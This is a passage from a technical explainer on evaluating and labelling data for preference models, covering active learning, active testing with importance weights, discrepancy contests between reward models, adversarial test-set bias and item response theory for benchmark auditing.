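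The ratings in these experiments describe the selected responses, not a policy trained on them. In a preliminary check, the researchers trained one policy on data chosen with the original scores and another on data chosen with the adjusted scores. Neither of two judge models rated one policy above the other. But both judges' verdicts often changed when the order of the two answers changed, and the trained policies barely improved on their starting point. The check therefore doesn't show whether the better selection improves a policy.

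## Choosing pairs by what their labels would reveal

In the earlier example, tracking accuracy over ten stages of training took about 5,600 labels, all on pairs drawn at random. Many of those labels would go to pairs that almost any preference model gets right. A developer with a large pool of unlabelled pairs and a limited budget may learn more by choosing which ones to label.

Which pairs to label depends on the purpose. Active learning selects pairs whose labels would most improve a model through training. Active testing selects pairs whose labels would most improve an estimate, such as the model's accuracy, and then corrects the estimate for the selection. A contest selects pairs on which two models disagree. The table shows four invented pairs and the probability each of two preference models assigns to the first response being better.

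| First and second response | Model A | Model B | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally funny jokes, of a kind A has trained on heavily | 50% | 50% | Testing A |
| Two answers on Icelandic tax law, which is new to A | 55% | 55% | Training A |
| A long answer and a short one | 90% | 10% | Comparing A with B |
| A sensible answer and gibberish | 99% | 99% | None of these |

More labels on the jokes would barely improve A, because people are split on them. A's errors on jokes still count towards its accuracy, though, and nobody can predict the individual errors. The tax pair is worth training on because A's uncertainty there comes from a lack of data. The third pair is the only one on which the models disagree, so its label will support one model over the other.

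In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) checked whether a standard rule from active learning also works for testing. The rule selects examples with uncertainty that more training data could remove. On an image classifier, it gave worse estimates of the model's loss than a simpler rule that counted all uncertainty, including the kind that more data can't remove.

### Selecting pairs to train on

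Uncertainty sampling is the oldest rule in active learning. For a preference model, it means labelling the pair whose score gap is closest to zero, which is the pair whose order the model is least sure of.

Optimal design also considers how much the existing labels already reveal about similar pairs. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of its features, with weights θ, and let z be the difference between the two responses' features. The score gap is then zᵀθ. The information about θ in the labels collected so far is

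$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,z_i z_i^{\top}$$

where pᵢ is the predicted probability that the first response in pair i wins. The uncertainty in a new pair's score gap is proportional to √(zᵀH⁻¹z), which is large when few labelled pairs had similar features. D-optimal design chooses pairs that make the determinant of H as large as possible, which shrinks the overall uncertainty about the weights. G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty in any pair's score gap.

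Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that these designs can waste labels on pairs whose order is already clear. If a confidence interval for the score gap runs from 1 to 5, it is wide, but the first response is better at every point in it. Their greedy rule labels the pair with the largest value of

$$D(z) - |z^{\top}\hat\theta|$$

where D(z) is half the width of the interval and θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights. The result is positive only if the interval includes zero. Three invented pairs show how the rules differ.

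| Pair | Estimated score gap | Half-width | Interval | Half-width minus gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.6 | −0.9 to 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0.1 |

A rule that selects the pair with the widest interval for labeling would pick pair 1. Uncertainty sampling would pick pair 3, and Zhao and Jun's rule picks pair 2.

They also prove that the difference can be large. In their example, d pairs have completely unrelated features, and every true score gap is 1 except for one small gap ε. Choosing by width alone takes on the order of d/ε² labels to settle every pair's order, because it keeps choosing pairs that are already settled. Their rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels for width alone and 200 for their rule, ignoring constants and logarithms.

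The experiments compared the rule with five others: random selection, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design, a rule that picks the pair with the widest interval, and selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and picks the first one that is uncertain enough. Each rule chose batches of 50 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless responses. Zhao and Jun trained only a scoring layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and averaged the results over 50 runs.

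Zhao and Jun's rule gave the highest accuracy on held-out pairs. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up. They say D-optimal design stalled because it ignores the labels it has collected, but their formula for it uses the current estimate of θ, which depends on those labels, so that explanation is incomplete.

Two larger preference models judged best-of-8 selection on 1,000 new prompts, and both favoured the new rule over all five alternatives on average. Some of the confidence intervals included zero, so the rule's advantage in selection is less certain than its advantage in accuracy.

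In a separate test on synthetic pairs, Zhao and Jun tried a second algorithm, which plans labels in rounds. Uncertainty sampling did worst in this test. The 40 hard pairs out of 100 all varied along one shared direction, and uncertainty sampling used most of its labels there, which revealed little about the rest. Imberg et al. (2020), in *Optimal Sampling in Unbiased Active Learning*, also found it worse than random selection on some datasets.

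None of these rules produces a usable validation set. They collect pairs that are hard for the current model, so accuracy on those pairs would be far lower than accuracy on the whole pool. The greedy rule also takes the top pair every time, so the other pairs have no chance of selection, and no weighting can correct for their absence.

### Correcting for a choice of hard pairs

Suppose a pool contains 100 hard pairs and 900 easy ones. A preference model orders 55% of the hard pairs and 95% of the easy ones correctly, so its accuracy on the pool is 91%. A developer who thinks hard pairs are more informative labels 80 of them and only 20 easy ones. On average, the model orders 44 of the labeled hard pairs and 19 of the labeled easy ones correctly, for a raw accuracy of 63%.

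Weighting each group by its share of the pool restores the right figure:

$$0.1 \times 55\% + 0.9 \times 95\% = 91\%$$

This is the same reweighting that corrects for a difference between validation and target pairs. It makes the estimate right on average, but the estimate's precision depends on how the developer divided the labels. The table compares four ways to divide 100 labels when the pool is treated as a sample from a larger supply of similar pairs.

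| Hard pairs labelled | Easy pairs labelled | Raw accuracy | Weighted accuracy | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 91% | 91% | 2.6 |
| 24 | 76 | 85% | 91% | 2.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 75% | 91% | 2.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 63% | 91% | 4.4 |

A random sample of 100 pairs, with no grouping, has a standard error of 2.9 points. The 100 labels in the 80-20 split give only as much precision as about 42 random ones. Each easy label represents 45 pairs, so a single unexpected error among the easy labels moves the estimate by 4.5 points. Hard pairs should get somewhat more than their proportional share of the labels, but most labels should still go to easy pairs because there are so many of them.

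The developer has to sort the pairs into hard and easy before seeing any labels, perhaps by the size of the score gap, because sorting them after seeing which ones the model got wrong would bias the weighted estimate. Imperfect sorting makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

### The best sampling rule for one model

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, derived the sampling probabilities that minimise the error of an estimate like this one. For accuracy, the probability of drawing pair x should be proportional to

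$$q(x) \propto \sqrt{(1-2R)\,(1-p(x)) + R^2}$$

where p(x) is the model's own probability that its choice is right and R is the error rate these probabilities predict for the whole pool. A preference model's score gap gives p(x) through the Bradley-Terry formula. Each labelled pair then gets a weight of 1/q(x), and the estimated accuracy is the total weight of the correctly ordered pairs divided by the total weight of all labelled pairs.

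In the example, R is 0.09. If the model is well calibrated, p(x) is 0.55 for hard pairs and 0.95 for easy ones. The formula makes each hard pair 2.8 times as likely to be drawn as each easy one, which gives the table's split of about 24 hard to 76 easy.

The gain in the example is small, but Sawade and colleagues found larger ones. They tested a spam filter that was wrong on 2.45% of messages, and 70 labels chosen by their rule gave about as accurate an estimate as 200 random ones. They also showed that active learning and active testing can share a budget. Of 220 labels, they used 120 for training, most chosen by uncertainty sampling, and 100 for testing. The resulting filter had an error rate of 4.9%, compared with 10.3% for one trained on random messages. Estimates of that rate were off by an average of 1.4 points with active testing and 1.7 with random testing.

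The method failed with naive Bayes, a simple classifier that is often extremely overconfident. The classifier made some errors with almost complete confidence, and the sampling rule rarely selected those cases, so random testing gave better estimates. A preference model with a strong bias towards length could cause the same failure. It would score long wrong answers far above correct ones, so the tester would seldom label those pairs. When the tester did label one, it would carry a heavy weight and distort the estimate.

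### Using a second model to find the errors

Kossen and colleagues address this overconfidence by using a surrogate, a second model that predicts the labels. The surrogate should make different mistakes from the model under test, but it doesn't have to be better. In one experiment on images of clothing, choosing samples by the tested network's own uncertainty worked worse than choosing them at random, while the best surrogate tried was a random forest, a much simpler model. For a preference model, the surrogate could be another preference model built on a different base model.

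Their method also avoids labelling the same item twice, which requires a different weight. Let u be the chance that random sampling would give a pair at step m, divided by the chance that the tester's rule gave it. If the pool has N pairs and the budget is M labels, the pair drawn at that step gets the weight

$$\text{weight} = \frac{(N-M)\,u + (M-m)}{N-m}$$

A pair that the rule favoured has a u below 1, so it counts for less. If all the remaining pairs are equally likely to be selected, u is 1 and so is every weight. The estimate is unbiased for any surrogate, as long as every remaining pair has some chance of being selected. Kossen and colleagues enforce a minimum probability so that no weight becomes very large.

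To estimate accuracy, they sample each item in proportion to the surrogate's probability that the tested model is wrong. This is ideal if the surrogate can identify every error with certainty. If it can give only the odds of an error, the rule samples the items with high error probabilities too heavily. In the example, the hard pairs would contribute 100 × 0.45 = 45 expected errors and the easy pairs 900 × 0.05 = 45, so each group would initially get half the draws. With a large pool, the standard error would be 2.9 points, the same as for random sampling. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the error probability would work better, and it gives nearly the same split as the formula from Sawade and colleagues.

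Kossen and colleagues found that their method needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling on two simpler sets of images and about half as many on a harder one. The gain was similar when they estimated accuracy instead of loss. They measured the median squared error over many runs. A median is hardly affected by a few runs with very large errors, which are the main danger when some weights are high.

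Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation the method needs by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retraining it. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model worked as a surrogate for testing the 70-billion-parameter version. Across four text-classification tasks, the typical squared error of the estimate fell by 32%, so the same error could be reached with about a third fewer labels.

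Active testing's main failure came from wrong labels. It did poorly on a set of film-review sentences when the 70-billion-parameter model served as both surrogate and tested model. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 sentences with the highest loss and found that 75% were mislabeled. The surrogate could not predict the losses caused by wrong labels, so these sentences had a low chance of selection and a high weight if drawn. Removing high-loss sentences from the pool solved the problem, and the smaller surrogate had worked well without this step.

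Preference labels are often less reliable than labels on film reviews, so the same problem could be worse for comparison pairs. Measuring accuracy limits the damage because a wrong label adds at most one error, whereas the logarithmic loss used in these experiments has no upper limit. A tester could ask for a second label whenever the model disagrees with the label on a heavily weighted pair, but would also have to recheck some pairs where the two agree. Otherwise, every correction would raise the model's measured accuracy.

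### Finding the better of two models

Comparing two preference models takes fewer labels than measuring either one, because only the pairs they order differently need labels. If both models put a pair in the same order, they are both right or both wrong, so the label can't change the difference between their accuracies.

Suppose models A and B disagree on 15% of a pool of pairs. For comparing their accuracy, labelling 100 of these disagreements at random is about as informative as labelling 670 random pairs from the whole pool, since only 100 or so of the 670 would be disagreements. If A is right on 60 of the 100, its accuracy on the pool is higher than B's by an estimated 0.15 × (60% − 40%), or 3 percentage points. These labels don't show whether the accuracies are 93% and 90% or 63% and 60%.

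*Active Comparison of Prediction Models*, by Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, derives the sampling rule that gives the best chance of detecting a real difference between two models. The full rule occasionally samples items on which the models agree, but drawing at random from the items on which they disagree did almost as well and doesn't require estimating the models' reliability. For two models, the method saved 70% to 90% of the labels needed to identify the better one. For more than two, averaging the sampling rules for every possible pair saved 60% to 85%.

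This kind of contest still estimates a difference on the original pool because each disagreement has a known chance of selection. It no longer does so if the tester takes only the most extreme disagreements.

### Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions

In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) used extreme disagreements to rank ten preference models. They had a language model rewrite prompts from six existing benchmarks to make them harder and less familiar, then selected 1,000 of them. Five models from a pool of 20 answered each prompt, which gave 10,000 possible comparisons.

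The team first rescaled each preference model's scores to run from 0 for its lowest score in the dataset to 1 for its highest. For models A and B and responses y₁ and y₂ to the same prompt, the discrepancy is

$$\Big|\big[s'_A(y_1)-s'_A(y_2)\big]-\big[s'_B(y_1)-s'_B(y_2)\big]\Big|$$

where s′ is the rescaled score. If A scores the responses 0.9 and 0.3 while B scores them 0.4 and 0.6, the score gaps are 0.6 and −0.2, and the discrepancy is 0.8. For each of the 45 pairings of the ten preference models, the team kept the ten comparisons with the highest discrepancy, making 450 in all.

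Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the better response in each comparison. A preference model won a point against its opponent if it agreed with Claude and the opponent didn't. The team used these points to rank the models with the Bradley-Terry formula, this time applied to preference models instead of responses. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked first with a score of 2.49, and QRM-Gemma-2-27B ranked second with 1.27. The difference of 1.22 corresponds to a 77% chance that the first would win a point between them.

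Claude's choices seem reliable. They matched the majority vote of three human researchers on 94.5% of 200 comparisons. The ranking was also stable when the team repeated the process five times with different prompts and response writers. Using five comparisons per pairing gave nearly the same order as using 100.

The ranking differed substantially from that on RewardBench 2. The most striking case was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which came last in the contest but ranked far higher on the benchmark. Luo and colleagues don't give a correlation between the two rankings, but they take the differences as a sign that static benchmarks overstate how well some models handle unfamiliar prompts.

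That is one possible reason, but the contest also changed the prompts, the response writers and the judge. In one published example, the question was what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers correctly explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth, and Claude preferred the more comprehensive one. A preference model that favours concise answers could lose many such points without being worse at recognising correct ones. Ranking the ten models on a large random sample from the same pool, with the same judge, would show how much of the change in ranking comes from selecting extreme cases.

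The last-placed model agreed with Claude on only 24.9% of its comparisons, but this doesn't mean that it is worse than guessing in general. The ten agreement rates average 49.9%, as expected if the two models in each pairing nearly always chose opposite responses, so that Claude agreed with exactly one of them. The formula doesn't guarantee opposite choices. If A's gap were 0.9 and B's 0.05, the discrepancy would be 0.85, higher than in the example above, even though both models prefer the same response. The average suggests that such cases were rare or balanced out.

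Rescaling is another weakness. If model A gives one absurd response an extremely low score, rescaling crowds all of A's other scores together near 1. The contest then mostly tests B's most confident predictions, because those pairs have the largest discrepancies between A and B.

Comparing models only on extreme cases can also favor the less accurate one. Suppose A and B disagree on 150 of 1,000 pairs. B is right on 8 of the 10 with the highest discrepancy, but A is right on 84 of the other 140. Overall, A is right on 86 of the disagreements and B on 64, so A is 2.2 points more accurate across the 1,000 pairs. The extreme cases are still useful, because best-of-N and PPO favor responses that a preference model badly overrates, and B's better record on them could therefore matter more than the 2.2 points. Luo and colleagues didn't train policies with the ten models, so it's still unknown whether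 their ranking predicts results in use.

The saving in labels is smaller than it first appears, because the paper calculates its 95.5% reduction by comparing its 450 labels with the 10,000 needed to label everything. A developer could instead label 450 random comparisons and use them for all ten models. Two models that disagree on 15% of comparisons would then have about 68 informative labels instead of 10. The team's test of random selection used only ten comparisons for each pairing, and the rankings were much less stable. The number of labels the contest needs also grows with the number of pairings, from 450 for ten models to 1,900 for twenty.

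Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned a preference model on 4,500 of the selected pairs. Its score on RewardBench 2 rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, with gains in mathematics and Ties and a loss of 5.4 points in Focus. They didn't train a model on 4,500 random pairs for comparison, so the gain may have come from the extra data and not from how they chose it.

### Test sets aimed at particular models

If a builder selects pairs because certain models get them wrong, those models will do badly on the resulting test, and so will models that make similar mistakes. Suppose models A, A′ and B each get 100 of 1,000 pairs wrong. A′ is built on the same base model as A and makes 50 of the same errors, while B makes 10 of them. On a test of just the 100 pairs that A got wrong, A scores 0%, A′ 50% and B 90%, although all three score 90% on the full set.

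*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured this effect with 18 language models, using a filtering method called AFLite on four existing test sets. One model, the adversary, converts each question into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers then predict the answer from those numbers, and AFLite removes the questions that most of them get right. The team repeated the filtering with each of the 18 models as the adversary and tested all 18 on every filtered set.

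Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when the adversary was built on the same base model, and none rose. The tested model and the adversary had been fine-tuned separately, so it isn't enough to avoid using the tested model itself as the adversary. The choice of adversary also changed how the other models ranked.

The filtering also favoured disputed labels. Two of the test sets had five human judgements per question, and the stronger the adversary, the less the judges agreed on the questions that remained. Some of those questions may have been hard, while others were ambiguous or had the wrong answer. Comparison pairs carry the same risk, because a competent preference model will often disagree with a wrong label.

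One reply to the objection is that the filtered sets were harder for nearly all the models, not just for the adversary and related models. Another is that stronger models still tended to rank above weaker ones on the two sets of common-sense questions. Some instability is also unavoidable in a very hard test. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary, and guessing would get about 33%. With scores so close together, a few questions could change the order.

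Phang and colleagues suggest using several different adversaries so that the test isn't aimed at one family of models. This costs more and doesn't solve the problem of disputed labels. For disputed pairs, they suggest collecting more judgements and scoring models on how well they predict how those judgements split. If six out of ten people prefer the first response, a preference model that gives it a 60% chance of being preferred should score better than one that gives it 95%.

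The contest by Luo and colleagues avoids the simplest form of this bias because it selects each comparison against both opponents equally. The bias returns if someone reuses the comparisons to test a new model. Suppose the original models are each 80% accurate and make independent errors. When two of them disagree, each is right half the time, so both average 50% on the comparisons chosen for their pairing. An equally accurate new model with independent errors would score 80% on those comparisons and appear far better. Real models share some errors, which would reduce the new model's advantage, but the test would still be easier for it than for the models used to build the set.

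Weighting can remove this bias if the builder draws pairs at random with known, unequal probabilities, and every pair in the pool has some chance of selection. If the builder publishes those probabilities with the labels, anyone can estimate a new model's accuracy on the original pool, even if that model played no part in the selection. The estimate won't be biased in favour of new models, but it may be imprecise, because probabilities chosen for one model can work poorly for another.

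## Treating pairs as test items

A contest between preference models finds pairs that separate those particular models. Examination boards have a more general problem, because they must choose questions before they know who will sit the exam. The standard method in psychometrics, the study of mental measurement, is item response theory (IRT), which estimates each question's properties from earlier test takers' results. IRT can be applied to preference models by treating each comparison pair as a question and each model as a test taker. A model answers correctly if it scores the chosen response higher than the rejected one.

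### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

IRT gives each test taker an ability θ, and each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a. In the two-parameter version, which Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, apply to language models, the chance of a correct answer is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Ability and difficulty share a scale, and a test taker whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The discrimination parameter, a, sets how quickly that chance rises with ability. If a is 2, a model half a unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and a model half a unit below it succeeds 27% of the time. If a is 0.5, the figures are 56% and 44%, so the item barely separates the two models.

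Researchers estimate all these numbers together from a table of which models got which items right. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they usually set the average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

Difficulty is different from margin. The pair with the short egg answer and the wrong one has a wide margin, but it would be difficult for any preference model that penalises brevity. Fitting an IRT model to the results would show this difficulty even if nobody knew the reason for it.

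The Fisher information of an item measures how precisely its result locates a test taker's ability:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. The table shows three invented items, each with a discrimination of 2, for a model with an ability of 0.

| Item | Difficulty | Chance of success | Information | Standard error from 100 such items |
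|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Matched | 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Hard | 2 | 2% | 0.07 | 0.38 |

The model will almost certainly pass the easy item and fail the hard one, and so would a slightly better or worse model. It takes about 14 items of either kind to give as much information as one item whose difficulty matches the model's ability. Doubling the discrimination of a matched item quadruples its information. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) adds up the information in whole benchmarks and finds that two older ones, BoolQ and HellaSwag, give little at any level of ability because their items are nearly alike in difficulty and discrimination.

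### The guessing floor

In the two-parameter formula, a weak enough test taker has almost no chance of success. But a preference model that scored responses at random would still get half of all pairs right. The three-parameter version, which *Lost in Benchmarks* (2025) sets out for language models, adds a floor c:

$$P = c + (1-c)\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Information then becomes

$$I = a^2\,\frac{1-P}{P}\left(\frac{P-c}{1-c}\right)^2$$

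When ability equals difficulty, this simplifies to

$$I = \frac{a^2}{4}\cdot\frac{1-c}{1+c}$$

With no guessing, the result is 0.25a². A pair has a guessing floor of 50%, which reduces the result to about 0.083a². A choice among four responses has a floor of 25% and gives 0.15a², 1.8 times as much as a pair. This quantifies the advantage that Malik and colleagues saw in a lower baseline.

The advantage is per item, but a set of four needs twice as many responses as a pair. Two separate pairs with the same discrimination would give 0.167a², slightly more than one set of four. Sets of four therefore make most sense when prompts are scarce, or when the test should resemble best-of-N sampling.

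Guessing also changes which items are useful. In the earlier table, a 50% guessing floor would cut the information in the easy item to 0.035 and in the hard one to 0.001. A correct answer to a very hard pair is almost no evidence of the model's ability, because it is probably luck. A pair is most informative about a model that has roughly an 81% chance of getting it right, rather than 50%.

However, preference models compute a score rather than guess, so they can do much worse than 50% when something in a pair misleads them. On RM-Bench's hard mathematics comparisons, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, Skywork's model was right only 28% of the time. If weak models reliably get a pair wrong and strong models don't, the pair's true floor may be near zero, and it could be three times as informative as a pair on which weak models split evenly.

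It is therefore safer to estimate the floor than to assume it. To find wrong labels, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, let the floor vary from item to item. Of all the constraints they tried changing, fixing the floor at chance hurt performance the most. But more parameters don't always help. *Lost in Benchmarks* compared versions with one to four parameters and found no consistent pattern in performance.

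### When stronger models do worse

Some items have negative discrimination, meaning the chance of success falls as ability rises. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) recommends checking for this to see whether an item measures the same thing as the rest of the test.

A wrong label is the simplest cause. Suppose a strong preference model has a 95% chance of ordering a pair correctly and a weak one has a 60% chance. If the label is wrong, the test marks the strong model correct 5% of the time and the weak one 40%.

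Land and Bikel used this pattern to audit seven benchmarks, including RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. They collected answers from 114 models to about 21,000 items. Only six of the models were preference models, and the rest were general language models that picked the best response or answer. For each item, the researchers fitted one curve in which an extremely strong model always agrees with the label and another in which it never does. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

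They flagged 874 items, about 5% of the items they fitted. To check the flags, GPT-5.4 read arguments from strong models on both sides and judged each label. Of the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear answer, it judged 95% to be mislabelled. The figure was 72.5% when items were ranked by low discrimination in an ordinary two-parameter model. It was 91.5% with a much simpler method, counting how many of the ten most able models gave answers that differed from the label, so a benchmark builder could get most of the benefit without IRT.

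These percentages partly measure agreement among strong models, since strong models produced both the flags and the verdicts. Removing GPT-5.4's own answers from the data didn't change precision among the top 100, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models share. The method also needs a large panel. Precision among the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven.

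A correct label can produce the same pattern. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions written and checked by experts. Land and Bikel treated its labels as correct, yet the method flagged six of the 165 items. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong answer. Land and Bikel therefore recommend that people review flagged items instead of relabelling them automatically.

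The test may also involve a second trait. In RM-Bench's chat domain, the method flagged 32% of the hard comparisons but only 15% of the easy ones. Each hard comparison pairs a brief, correct response with a detailed one that contains a planted error. Land and Bikel suggest that brevity can be a bigger fault than the planted error, in which case the label is questionable. But a developer who cares mainly about factual accuracy would still want those pairs. Deleting every item with negative discrimination could remove the only items that reveal a bias common among otherwise strong models.

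The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 agreed with the suspicious labels far too often, matching 78% of them on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for the other preference models. The method flagged about 10% of the RewardBench 2 items in the study, so if the same difference applied there, it would add about 4 points to the model's accuracy. This is apparently the model that came last in the contest by Luo and colleagues, despite ranking much higher on RewardBench 2.

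Land and Bikel offer two explanations. The model's 40 million training pairs may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or its developers may have tuned it towards them. Skywork hasn't released the training data, so the researchers couldn't check. A preference model could also share a benchmark's labelling patterns without having seen its labels.

In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) check each result separately for signs that it is suspicious. They take the difference between the actual result (1 or 0) and the predicted chance of success, P, and divide it by √(P(1 − P)). A success with a predicted chance of 10% scores 0.9/0.3, or 3. To test the method, they changed some failures into successes and compared the results with predictions fitted to the original data. An altered result ranked above an unaltered one more than 99.5% of the time. However, they altered failures by weak models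 on hard items, where a success is easiest to recognise as suspicious. A strong model that had memorised the labels for moderately difficult items would be harder to detect.

### Testing for family bias

An item may be fair to most models but favour one family. Psychometricians test for this kind of bias by checking whether people of equal ability from two groups have the same chance of success on the item. If they don't, the item shows differential item functioning.

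Preference models could be grouped by base model. Suppose Llama-based and Qwen-based preference models have equal overall ability, but the Llama-based models get a certain pair right 80% of the time and the Qwen-based models get it right 50% of the time. The pair favours the Llama-based models, perhaps because Llama wrote the chosen response. The comparison has to hold ability constant because otherwise every pair would appear to favour the better family.

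Few families have enough preference models to test a single pair. With ten models in each group, the 30-point difference in the example has a standard error of 20 points. Testing 2,000 pairs at the usual 5% level would also produce about 100 false alarms. It is more practical to test whole categories, such as all the pairs in which Llama wrote only the chosen response.

In the earlier self-preference example, the Llama-based model beat its rival when Llama wrote only the chosen responses and lost when Llama wrote only the rejected ones. Such a reversal is good evidence of bias, because a difference in ability would favour the same model both times.

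This test can only find pairs that favour a family more than the rest of the set does. If Llama wrote the chosen response in every pair, the bonus would raise the Llama-based models' results throughout the test. IRT would treat it as ability, and no pair would stand out. The builder therefore needs some pairs where a given source wrote the chosen response and others where it wrote the rejected one.

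A builder can keep biased pairs but try to estimate the bias and remove its effect. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) does this for language models that a judge compares in pairs. It adds terms to the Bradley-Terry formula for each judge's affinity for each model and for the order and length of the responses. The aim is to keep a model's estimated ability from depending on which judges and prompts the test used. If the judges were preference models, the affinity term could measure how much each one favours a given response source. Separating favouritism from a real difference in quality would require trusted labels or judges from several families.

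### Shorter benchmarks

Most work on IRT for language models aims to make benchmarks cheaper to run. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) used published results from 395 language models, with three-quarters of the models for fitting and the rest for testing. They grouped questions with similar IRT parameters and kept one question from each group, weighted by the group's size. They then combined the weighted result with IRT predictions for the questions left out.

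On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions, 100 selected questions estimated a model's full score to within about 2 points on average. A plain random sample of 100 would be off by nearly 4 points on average for a model with 65% accuracy.

Careful item selection may add little to the accuracy of predicted scores. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with 50 items per test. One method picked the items at random and predicted the full score with a regression fitted to other models' results. It reduced the average error by 37% compared with the plain average of a random sample. Keeping the best of 10,000 random sets increased the reduction only to 42%. The combined IRT method from *tinyBenchmarks* achieved a 30% reduction.

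All these gains depended on the new models resembling the old ones. When Zhang and colleagues fitted the methods to weaker models and tested them on the strongest, most did no better than the plain average. The exception, which kept a modest advantage, was a method that predicts the result on every item, then corrects the total using its errors on a random sample. *tinyBenchmarks* had reported good results on newer models, but a newer model on a public leaderboard isn't necessarily stronger than the older ones.

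Adaptive testing chooses each item based on the answers so far. Hofmann and colleagues start with an ability estimate, ask the question that is most informative at that level, update the estimate and repeat. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same loop to safety tests.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the items to 102 language models, then tested six others at 61 to 94 points during training. The table compares adaptive testing with random questions scored in two ways. Rank error is the average distance between a model's estimated rank and its rank on another benchmark of the same skill. Jumpiness is how much the result changes from one point in training to the next. Lower is better for both.

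| Measure | Questions | Random, scored by accuracy | Random, scored by ability | Adaptive, scored by ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank error | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| Rank error | 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| Rank error | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Jumpiness | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| Jumpiness | 100 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| Jumpiness | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

Scoring by ability accounts for most of the improvement in rank error, and with 500 questions the three methods give nearly the same results. Adaptive selection mainly makes the results steadier, but it also avoids bad labels. A set of 100 random MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while an adaptive set contained 0.01. This is expected because mislabelled items tend to have low discrimination, and the selection rule multiplies by the square of discrimination (a²).

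Preference models would probably benefit less from choosing items adaptively. A language model in training goes from near-random to competent, so the right difficulty changes enormously. Candidate preference models for the same job are usually much closer in ability, so a single set of pairs at about their level should work for all of them.

*DualEval* found that a small share of items carries most of the information about ranking. Li and colleagues tested 18 leading language models on 400 to 600 items in each of coding, mathematics and specialist knowledge. In all three areas, the ranking from the most informative 10% of items had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the ranking from the full set. With 30% of the items, the correlation was at least 0.99.

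These correlations probably overstate how well the method works on new models, because the same 18 models supplied the item parameters, the full ranking and the results on the smaller set. In each area, at least half of the items had no checkable answer, so a preference model scored the responses. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with a different preference model, the two rankings of the 18 models had a correlation of only 0.25 on everyday questions, where no item had a checkable answer. An item can therefore look informative because of the preference model that graded it.

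### What this saves for preference models

These methods save computation but don't reduce labelling, because estimating an item's difficulty with IRT requires labels to show whether each model got it right. For most preference models, scoring a few thousand pairs takes little computation, and labelling them is most of the work. Adaptive testing would help more with preference models that write out long reasoning before they choose.

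To save labels, a builder would have to predict a pair's properties before labelling it. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for the written criteria that judges use to grade responses, with a network trained to predict each criterion's difficulty from its text. The predictions correlated with actual difficulty at 0.38 to 0.48, which might be enough to rule out some uninformative pairs but not to choose a test set precisely.

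Scoring pairs with a preference model takes little compute, so after labelling fresh pairs from its own policy, a developer can run dozens of public preference models on them and estimate the item parameters without buying more labels. The developer could use the results to find suspicious labels and check whether the pairs are the right difficulty for the candidate models. Closely related models add less information than the same number of unrelated ones, so Land and Bikel left out models whose patterns of right and wrong answers were too similar.

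Besides their audit, at least one other study has fitted IRT to preference-model benchmarks. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, fitted a two-parameter model to four such benchmarks, including RewardBench 2 with 174 preference models, to see how much of the variation came from the judges and how much from the items. When every model scores every pair, ranking the models by ability differs from ranking them by accuracy only to the extent that discrimination varies between pairs. Neither study used the item parameters to build a shorter test and check whether it picked preference models that worked better in use.

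### More than one ability

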